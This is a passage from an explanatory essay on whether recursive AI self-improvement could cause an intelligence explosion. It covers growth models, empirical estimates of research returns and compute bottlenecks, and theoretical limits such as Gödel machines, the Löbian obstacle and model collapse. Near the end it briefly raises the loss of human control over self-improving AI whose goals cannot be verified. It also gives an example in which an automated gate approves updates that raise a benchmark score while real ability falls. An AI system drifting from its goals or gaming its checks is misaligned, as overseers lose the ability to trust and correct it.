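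Part of this difference arises because growth is added once a year instead of continuously, just as bank interest grows more slowly when it is added annually. With p = 1, where there is no explosion, the same change would lower the four-year figure from 55 to 16. But here the change also prevents the total from becoming infinite, rather than just slowing its growth. Only five generations fit into five years, and each adds a finite amount, so the total has to be finite. This remains true if p is 2 or 20, or if the gain per generation grows exponentially with A.

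The growth is nevertheless faster than exponential. A doubles in the first year, almost triples in the fifth and increases ninefold in the tenth, by which time it has passed 300,000.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result without dividing time into steps. In their version, the size of the AI workforce depends on how capable AI was some fixed time ago. If the delay is three months, AI's past capabilities already determine the size of the workforce for the next three months, and a finite workforce produces a finite gain. The same argument applies to each three-month period after that, so a singularity never arrives, however strong the feedback is. The proof covers only loops with such a delay, so it would not apply if some other part of the process fed back instantly.

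Burtsev shows how the delay limits the speed of amplification. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology and defines it as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. If that number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes a year, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most 50% a year, even with unlimited research effort. Cutting the cycle to six months would raise the maximum to 125% a year.

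### When infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time

A singularity is still possible if the generations themselves get shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had the essential idea in 1985, and Ord gives a simplified version of it. Suppose that AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and that doubling their speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on those computers, so they now think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

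2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After three doublings, three and a half of the four years have passed. The infinitely many doublings that remain all take place in the last six months.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) also includes spending in its model. The model begins when AI matches the whole community of computer scientists, and it assumes that a community of that size halves the cost of computing every four years. If people then spend enough each year to buy machines equivalent to the original community at the starting price, the model reaches infinity, or a singularity, in under five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, between 21 and 22. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the singularity take less than five times as long to arrive, because most of the growth comes from computing getting cheaper.

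Ord turned the idea of shrinking generations into a general theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. A singularity occurs if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite total, capability never rises by more than that total, even after infinitely many generations. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains don't, all the generations finish by a single fixed date, and by then capability has passed every finite level.

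For the loop to run away, its generations have to get shorter quickly enough. If they last one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their length shrinks towards zero, but the total time still grows without limit. A hundred generations take about five years and a million take about 14. If instead each generation is 10% shorter than the last, starting from one year, even an endless series of them takes only ten years in total.

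The condition on capability is very weak. In that ten-year example, AI would reach infinity even if each generation added just one point to A. But easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord describes a loop which has no singularity even though each generation multiplies A by 2 to the power of A, because its generation times shrink only as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. A loop whose gains shrink towards zero can have a singularity, provided that the gains still add up to infinity and the generation times shrink slightly faster.

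A singularity therefore depends mainly on how short the cycle can become, whereas Good's argument and most of the later debate are about how much better each machine is than the last. The required cycle soon becomes absurdly short. In the ten-year example, the hundredth generation would have to be designed, trained and put to work in about 15 minutes.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

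Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. The loops in AI development differ enormously in length. Rewriting an agent's harness can take seconds, improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements unless the slower ones also make progress. RSI might greatly shorten all the loops, but each probably has some minimum length.

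If generations have a minimum length, there is no singularity, but percentage growth can still keep rising. The smooth equation with a fixed exponent can't produce this combination, because any p above 1 leads to infinity. In 2003, Moravec found a smooth exception by replacing the power of A with A · (1 + log A), which gave what he called a "vastly fast double exponential" with no singularity. Squaring the logarithm brought the singularity back. Among smooth equations, then, such growth occurs only in a narrow range, but with a minimum generation length, every loop whose gains grow more than in proportion to A will produce it.

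Such growth can be faster than growth with a singularity until just before the singularity. Moravec's double exponential, started from 1 at the same initial speed as the cases in the table, reaches about 2 × 10²³ after four years, while the p = 1.2 curve reaches 3,125. The p = 1.2 curve overtakes it only in the last instants before its singularity at year five. Li and colleagues give a more concrete example, with a three-month delay and illustrative parameters. The logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a tenfold gain becomes a hundredfold gain, and then a ten-thousandfold one.

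The default also means rising growth rates are poor evidence of an approaching singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the smooth equation would imply that it was heading for infinity. Ord points out that the pattern could continue indefinitely without reaching it. Shrinking doubling times are no better evidence. In the example with one-year generations, the doubling time falls from a year to about four months by the tenth year and keeps falling towards zero, even though every generation takes exactly a year.

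Ord expects something less extreme than a double exponential. He finds it plausible that each generation will improve AI by a roughly constant percentage while the generations get shorter, until they reach their minimum length. Suppose each one improves AI by 20%. With one generation a year, AI improves by 20% a year. Growth is faster than exponential while the generation time falls, and by the time it reaches a month, AI is improving nearly ninefold a year. If the generations can't get any shorter than that, growth becomes exponential again, though far steeper than before. Eventually AI approaches some ceiling and levels off.

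This path has features of both visions, since progress really does accelerate but the acceleration ends for an ordinary reason. People living through the middle of it might not find that ending reassuring, because ninefold growth each year would soon advance AI very far.

### Why modellers don't believe in the infinity

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* whose title gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years. The curve had the same form as the growth equation with p = 2, so the population's doubling time was always about half the time left until the singularity. The population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. On the curve, the doubling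 time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025.

The curve fitted well until the 1990s and then failed badly. The exact day was a joke, as November 13 was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the original paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. According to *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026), von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and suggested that social, biological or ecological limits would take over first.

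People who model intelligence explosions treat the infinities in their models in much the same way. Solomonoff wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid near that point. Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues also read "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where their model breaks down. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes capability will really become infinite.

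A model that predicts infinite growth must eventually fail, but it can be useful until then. Von Foerster's curve described an accelerating population for some three decades after he published it. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) argues that such models can predict when growth will change character, even though nothing reaches infinity. Solomonoff used his model this way. He thought that infinity was "a bit high", but that AI's research capacity could well grow a hundredfold in the 11 years before the predicted date. That much growth would transform science even if the curve then levelled off.

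Even if the model holds, the date it predicts is less certain than the formula suggests. Li and colleagues replaced smooth progress with separate discoveries that arrive at random times. With their illustrative parameters, the smooth equation puts the singularity 16.65 months away. If each discovery improves AI by 1%, chance hardly matters, and 90% of the simulated dates fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If progress comes instead from rare discoveries that each improve AI tenfold, the range widens to between about 7 and 57 months, and knowing the parameters exactly wouldn't narrow it.

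Measuring p today also can't establish that a singularity lies ahead. The growth equation assumes a constant exponent, but Cunningham and colleagues expect that it will probably change, for example when a shortage of data or experimental compute begins to hold research back. The condition for a singularity applies to the whole path from here to infinity. Ord points out that a loop that looks too weak now could strengthen later, and one that looks explosive could weaken. He would count a measured exponent above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion, and would also want to know how the exponent has been changing and how short the generations could become.

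## Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In the growth models, the loop runs away if λ, the effect of extra research effort, is greater than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Researchers can't observe either number directly, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, from past progress.

In Jones's equation, the percentage growth of efficiency is proportional to R^λ / A^β, where R is research input and A is efficiency. If growth stayed steady while both R and A rose, the extra input must have just offset the growing difficulty, which gives

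λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research input)

For example, if research input in some field doubles every year and efficiency doubles every eight months, the ratio of efficiency doublings to input doublings is 1.5. If efficiency doubles only every 18 months, the ratio is 0.67, and a loop with no outside help would gradually lose speed.

### Estimates from past progress

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this ratio in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their range as 1 to 4 and compares it with other estimates. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2 from the history of computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ege Erdil and his co-authors estimated 0.83 from chess programs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill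 estimated 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and their range for language models (1.07 to 3.21) is entirely above 1.

Davidson and Houlden's range covers very different futures. If AI researchers never duplicated each other's work, a ratio of 1.2 would make each doubling of efficiency take 11% less time than the one before. At 3.6 it would take 39% less time, and at 0.4 it would take almost three times as long. Both Forethought reports also assume that AI can already do all of the research.

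The ratio also depends on what counts as research input. Tadepalli counts only staff, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year at the leading companies. Cunningham and colleagues also count the chips used for experiments. They assume that input and efficiency have both tripled every year, which makes the ratio exactly 1. Tadepalli uses a lower figure for efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing that by Cunningham and colleagues' figure for input growth gives 0.84, while dividing their efficiency growth by Tadepalli's staff growth gives 1.28. Reasonable ways of counting can therefore put the loop on either side of the threshold.

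### If experiments need chips

AI could supply millions of researchers, but they would have to share the same chips for their experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A company's response to prices provides some evidence of this elasticity. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use only 41% more.

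The table shows how research effort changes when the number of researchers rises and compute stays fixed. Effort starts at 1, and researchers and compute start out equally important.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, effort can never rise above 2, however many AI researchers join. Any elasticity below 1 imposes such a ceiling, so the loop could then run away only if ideas got easier to find as AI improved. But in that case, a constant number of human researchers could have started an explosion without AI's help. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible, so in their view, whether the loop can run away depends almost entirely on whether the elasticity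 is above or below 1.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, using how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. When they measured compute in raw amounts, Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that chips and researchers can easily replace each other.

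They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. A company with ten times as many chips gains nothing by this measure if its frontier models also need ten times as much compute. Because models grew so quickly, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Using this measure, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

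The two results disagree sharply, and the data don't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the raw-compute version than for the one that accounts for the size of frontier models. But accounting for model size changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the raw-compute version were correct.

Both versions rest on only 27 annual observations, with many gaps filled by guesswork. The worst gap is in research compute. Whitfill and Wu knew of one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong."

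The first estimate also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across different subsets and assumptions, but when they calculated that price differently, the elasticity in the raw-compute version fell from 2.58 to 0.89. With an elasticity below 1, even the favourable version would imply a ceiling.

Researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by learning from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of a frontier run is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. But if the elasticity of substitution between chips and research labor is below 1, a fixed advantage of this kind only raises the limit on how fast research can go. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

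A limited supply of chips can slow the feedback loop long before stopping it. Todd cites Greenblatt's estimate that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and calculates that this would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He also suggests watching chip rental prices, which used to fall by around 30% a year but rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. Prices should rise if AI can do increasingly valuable work with a limited supply of chips, but ordinary customers' demand for coding agents could also explain the increase.

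METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic in the coming year, but this is weak evidence against a ceiling because the company has been adding chips all along.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In models with a single measure of efficiency, enough poor researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with each unit of compute. When AI gets better at a task it can already do, that counts as a gain in efficiency.

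A runaway loop needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but progress is still limited by how quickly people do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the AI workforce is spread more thinly and doesn't grow.

To measure efficiency, Tadepalli starts with the compute needed to run a model that reaches a given score on graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for better hardware, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year. He combines that figure with three estimates of how fast training has become more efficient to get the 2.5-fold annual improvement mentioned above. Dividing that improvement by the growth in staff gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

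He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. This gives capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold.

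The 60% figure may be too high. The longest task in the benchmark takes a person about 30 hours, so the benchmark includes nothing like directing a research programme for a year. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested struggled with the kind of judgement that such work requires. But at the bottom of Tadepalli's range, where each doubling automates about 30% of the remaining work, the capability returns would still be roughly 1.4 if his other figures held.

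Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, only the capability condition held, and slow efficiency growth prevented an explosion. He stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect what researchers have published rather than how likely each value is.

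His more useful finding is that the outcome depends most on the speed of efficiency growth. An explosion never happened when that speed was in the slowest fifth of the simulated values, but happened 85% of the time when it was in the fastest fifth. Knowing the speed exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The finding also suggests a target for regulation, because in his model lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion, however fast capability improved.

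That conclusion depends on his model, which includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips those researchers need for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, the loop could stall even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. But he may be underestimating the loop's strength, because he treats research taste far beyond the human level as only a gain in efficiency, and because his model always leaves some tasks to people.

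### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, ask how much today's models strengthen the research that produces the next ones. They multiply three numbers:

(returns to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency)

If the returns to research, multiplied by the effect of AI progress on research effort, exceed 1, AI progress accelerates without more staff or chips. One analysis sets the returns to research at 1 and measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

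To see how close AI companies are to that, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume the older model gave researchers no net help, and for the newer one they use the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic staff reported with Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

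By this calculation, the loop has a bit more than half the strength it needs. The comparison is rough, because the fourfold gain and the 16 points belong to different models. It probably also overstates the loop's strength, since staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster human work is only one part of research effort. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and prolonged acceleration.

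The conclusion also depends on the returns to research. If those returns were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%, and the 9% gain would slightly exceed it.

An average since early 2025 may also hide a recent rise. Todd notes that Anthropic's researchers reported a twofold gain with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview a couple of months later. Taken at face value, that second doubling would have been enough for a self-sustaining loop if Mythos Preview scored less than about five points above Opus 4.6. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the return on each point to be increasing.

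But a loop that passed the threshold could fall back below it, because Amdahl's law applies to training as well. If training involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI makes only one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and improving that process further can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They think AI will probably help most with the parts of training whose results are easy to check, so progress could speed up for a while and then stall until the other parts improve.

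Data might hold back progress in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, some of the gains counted as better software in the historical estimates came from data that companies paid for. Better filtering of web text can be a one-time gain, but AI may be able to help create the practice tasks that models use later in training.

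### Naam's case and the replies

Ramez Naam, whose numerical argument against an explosion resembles Chollet's, is more pessimistic about the loop. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He credits the model from Cunningham and colleagues in his chart of the loop's strength, but they found a much smaller shortfall.

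Differing trust in company staff could explain much of the gap. If we replace the reported fourfold gain with Greenblatt's figure of 1.6, the return drops from 9% per point to about 3%, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself, which is the bottom of Naam's range. Naam still expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of other technologies, and adds that he could be wrong, as many forecasters who underestimated AI have been.

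Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's supporting arguments: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability produces less acceleration than the last, steady progress takes exponentially more money and compute, and progress shows no sign yet of speeding up. Smith also reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress is becoming more expensive, and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

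Rising costs alone don't show that the loop is too weak. Every model in this section allows for ideas getting harder to find, and the returns to research depend on how that difficulty compares with the gains from extra effort. If efficiency and research spending both tripled every year, progress would look very expensive, but the returns would be exactly 1.

Naam's argument that progress isn't speeding up depends on which index is used. Todd describes an estimate that put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's index, though Anthropic's own index showed about six months of progress in two months. A reader of Todd's essay says the estimate came from a chart in which Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale. Todd would give more weight to Anthropic's index because he believes it contains more of the coding and agent tasks that matter for a feedback loop, while mathematics has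 more influence at the top of Epoch AI's index.

The result of the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues can depend on how an index weights different skills, but not on the size of its units. If every point became two, each point would add half as much research effort, but each gain in efficiency would be worth twice as many points, so the two effects would cancel out.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic weakened this part of Naam's case, at least for one company. His main claim could still hold, because a feedback loop with a fifth of the strength needed to sustain itself can still speed up research while the numbers of chips and staff are growing.

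The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, expects the loop to strengthen suddenly. He points out that models went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in mathematics in 2026, and argues that AI research, like mathematics, has the advantage that a computer can check the answers. The agent experiments support his argument for tasks such as making training faster. But a computer can't check many decisions about what to study, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that progress could accelerate on easily tested skills without spreading to broader ones.

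### Can software improve without more chips?

| Source | Data | Important assumption | Does the loop sustain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Past software efficiency and research input | AI does all the research | Probably: returns of 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | AI does all the research | Uncertain: 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | Four companies, 2014–2024 | Experiments needn't grow with frontier models | Possibly: elasticity of 2.58 |
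| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | The same companies | Experiments must grow with frontier models | Very unlikely: elasticity near 0 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency trends, METR's time horizons, staff growth | Chips for experiments never run short | Uncertain: returns of 1.07 and 3.45 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Capability scores and staff surveys | Returns to research are 1 | Not yet: 9% per point, against a threshold of 15% |
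| Naam | The best data available in September 2026 | Today's feedback is a good guide | No: 5 to 10 times too weak |

Some of these verdicts are compatible. Naam and Cunningham et al. judge the loop as it is now, while Davidson, writing separately with Eth and with Houlden, considers one in which AI has taken over all the research. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself today but become strong enough once AI can do the tasks that now hold it back.

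Researchers disagree more deeply over whether software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because only one of them requires experiments to keep pace with larger models. The same assumption affects how fast efficiency grows, which mattered most in Tadepalli's simulations. One of his sources is a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations. Gundlach's team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training.

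A factor of 2.6 over 11 years is about 9% a year. Given the growth in staff, that rate implies returns of roughly 0.1, and a loop that weak would quickly stop sustaining itself. At the other extreme, Ho has estimated that efficiency across all of AI development improves tenfold a year, which would imply returns of about 2.7.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the pessimistic reading with an extreme formula:

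capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling both raises it to 400. If AI development worked like this, even a perfect automated researcher would soon have to wait for more chips.

They also offer a more optimistic explanation for Gundlach's result. Companies expected to have far more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale and little reason to look for ones that get more out of the chips they already had. Researchers with a fixed supply might have found different improvements. All the estimates in the table use data from years when AI compute was growing rapidly, so they can't show which explanation is right.

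## Are there limits in principle to what a system can do for itself?

New data could change any estimate of how strong the feedback loop is, but arguments from logic, information theory and physics are supposed to hold whatever the data show. Some people think these arguments rule out a total recursive system or an intelligence explosion. Several of them are theorems, so their relevance depends on their assumptions and on how far above today's AI the limit would lie.

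A proof that improvement must end does not show that it will end soon. The self-improving system imagined earlier, which rises from 100 to 110 in its first round but never reaches 120, would never catch up with human researchers who score 125. But if the best researchers score 105, it would overtake them in the first round despite the limit at 120.

### Improvement by proof

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is better than making none. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. Its builders supply axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its goal, the resources its actions use and what they know about its environment. The searcher works systematically through possible proofs until it finds one showing that a particular rewrite has higher expected value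 than leaving the code alone. The program then makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher too.

Schmidhuber proved that no such change can be short-sighted. If the machine left its code alone, it would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching now beats not switching already takes those later rewrites into account. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and that someone can write the goal as a formula. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, the guarantee is worth little in practice.

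Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a machine that changes itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement has to ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber thought this shouldn't worry anyone, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people adopt unproved improvements all the time. Proving that it is worthwhile to double the speed of a subroutine may be easy, but nobody can prove from axioms that a new training method will make a language model a better researcher, so engineers try the method and measure the result. A machine that required proof would probably stop improving far below human ability. The limit doesn't apply to systems that test their changes instead, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

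A machine that relies on proof faces a further difficulty when it builds a successor that does the same. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can reason about its own proofs can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove an action safe, and it designs a cleverer successor with the same axioms and the same rule. To approve the successor in advance, the agent would have to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. It can do this only for actions it can already prove safe itself, so it would have to work through the successor's decisions beforehand, which defeats the purpose of building something cleverer. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

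LessWrong's *Tiling agents* explains the Löbian obstacle as a problem of trust for agents that repeatedly build similar or slightly better versions of themselves. An agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation reasons less powerfully than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who described the problem in 2013, also found two constructions that avoid this decline. In both, every agent in an infinite series can justify activating the next, and their reasoning power never falls below a level fixed at the start. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid the problem.

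The obstacle matters only to agents that require proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI has succeeded through statistical learning rather than logic. It adds that any proof about the outside world rests on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. Demski's *Understanding Trust* later sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs.

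The Löbian obstacle therefore limits what anyone can guarantee about a self-improving system more than it limits the system's ability. AI could far surpass the human level by trial and error while nobody could prove that the next version would keep the same goals, which is bad news for people who worry about losing control.

### Improvement by testing

Testing has limits too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or an AI reviewer, that decides whether a system should adopt a proposed change. The paper proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

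The proof uses a program designed to defeat the gate. Suppose the current program fails some task, and the proposed replacement begins by running the gate on its own code. If the gate accepts the replacement, it fails the task, and if the gate rejects it, it succeeds, so the gate is wrong either way. Keeping the gate secret makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists, and a gate that decides partly at random does no better.

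The theorem assumes that programs can run for as long as they like. In practice, companies set time limits and test a finite number of candidates. The gate can then run every candidate and will find an improvement, as measured by the time-limited test, if there is one. The trick fails because no candidate has enough time to run the gate.

Even so, the measured score can rise while the system gets worse. Moser and colleagues construct such a case. With a benchmark of 100 tasks, the agent can at first solve all of them, but too slowly to finish any within the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one task and leaves it unable to solve another. After 50 updates, its score has risen to 50, but the number of tasks it can solve given enough time has fallen from 100 to 50. The gate would approve every update, even though no part of the system is trying to deceive anyone.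 An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

None of this limits how capable a system can become. Moser and colleagues write that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement. A gate can also make mistakes and still be useful. If two of every three accepted changes raise a system's ability by 10% and the third lowers it by 5%, the system is still about 15% better after all three. AI has improved even though human reviewers also approve bad changes and reject good ones.

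### Learning from one's own output

Language models can generate as much text as anyone could want, so they might seem able to train their successors without outside help. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why imitation alone isn't enough. If Q is the range of outputs the old model produces, with their probabilities, and R is the same for its successor, then the successor's average error when it trains on the old model's output is

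H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model Q is and doesn't depend on the successor R. D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q and is zero only when they are identical, so the best possible imitator is an exact copy.

A successor trained on a limited number of samples does worse than that. Diversity here means the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. If each generation simply reproduces the frequencies in N samples from the last, it keeps on average a fraction 1 − 1/N of the last generation's diversity. With 100 samples per generation, half the diversity is lost after 69 generations, and eventually only one output remains. With a million samples, losing half takes nearly 700,000 generations. Sampling error alone therefore degrades a large model slowly, though real training introduces other errors. Researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse.

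Outside data can prevent it, and the share can be surprisingly small. Zenil and colleagues no longer hold that the share must stay above some minimum. The outcome depends on the total amount of correction over time. Suppose real data make up half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on. The share shrinks towards zero, but only 1% of the original error remains after 99 updates, and the error keeps falling. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

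Studies of model collapse appear to conflict, partly because they use different training procedures. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which even a tiny fraction of synthetic data kept larger training sets from improving models. Zenil and colleagues cite experiments in which models did not degrade because researchers kept the original data and added synthetic data to it. AI companies can keep their old data and filter what their models generate, so the worst case isn't inevitable.

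The theorem about copying also assumes that the successor imitates everything the old model produces. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems, and a checker removes its wrong answers before the next model trains on the rest. The next model learns only from correct answers, so it can surpass the old one. Without such a filter or another outside signal, the limit would apply at whatever level the model had already reached, whether below human ability or far above it.

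### Do running code and experiments count?

Zenil and colleagues accept many kinds of outside signal. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof however high the model's confidence in it, a computer can time a program, and an experiment can contradict a theory. AlphaGo Zero generated all its own practice games, but the rules of Go determined who won. The signal doesn't have to come from people, so the argument allows for a total recursive system that runs its own experiments.

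For open-ended progress, Zenil and colleagues also require "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit models such as programs or equations and testing what follows from them. They define this by what a system does, so a neural network that writes a program, runs it and revises it after a failure would qualify. They no longer regard Fable and Astra as purely statistical language models, and consider them better, though still limited, candidates for this kind of work. Their argument therefore applies much less to today's coding agents than to a model that only imitates text.

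A small experiment used 48 sequences of zeros and ones, each produced by a hidden rule. A learner saw the first eight digits and then updated its guess about the rule 14 times. When it treated its own predictions as evidence, it ended up predicting later digits with 54% accuracy, barely better than chance. When an outside source gave it the true value of one randomly chosen digit at each update, it reached 99%. In both cases the learner's guess fit all the evidence it had accepted, so a perfect fit did not show that its predictions were improving. The size of the gap is unsurprising, because the outside source was revealing parts of the answer.

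Information theory doesn't rule out progress on fixed data either. Computation can't create information about the outside world that its inputs lacked, but it can make the information they do contain usable. For example, the factors of a large number follow from the number, but finding them may take an enormous amount of computation. A system could likewise get much better at using the data it already has.

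AI research has unusually many sources of outside feedback. An agent can train a small model and measure its errors on human text the model has never seen, which gives a result that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. The practical limits are how long the tests take and how much they cost. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that already picked the best available hypothesis 90% of the time became only 2% to 12% faster when it picked the best one every time.

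### Judging one's own work

Many research decisions have no quick test, so a system has to rely on judgement. Chen and colleagues rank formal proof checkers as the strongest kind of check and a model's unaided opinion of its own work as the weakest. They cite a study in which nine models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. The revisions also made the text more like what the revising model would have written itself.

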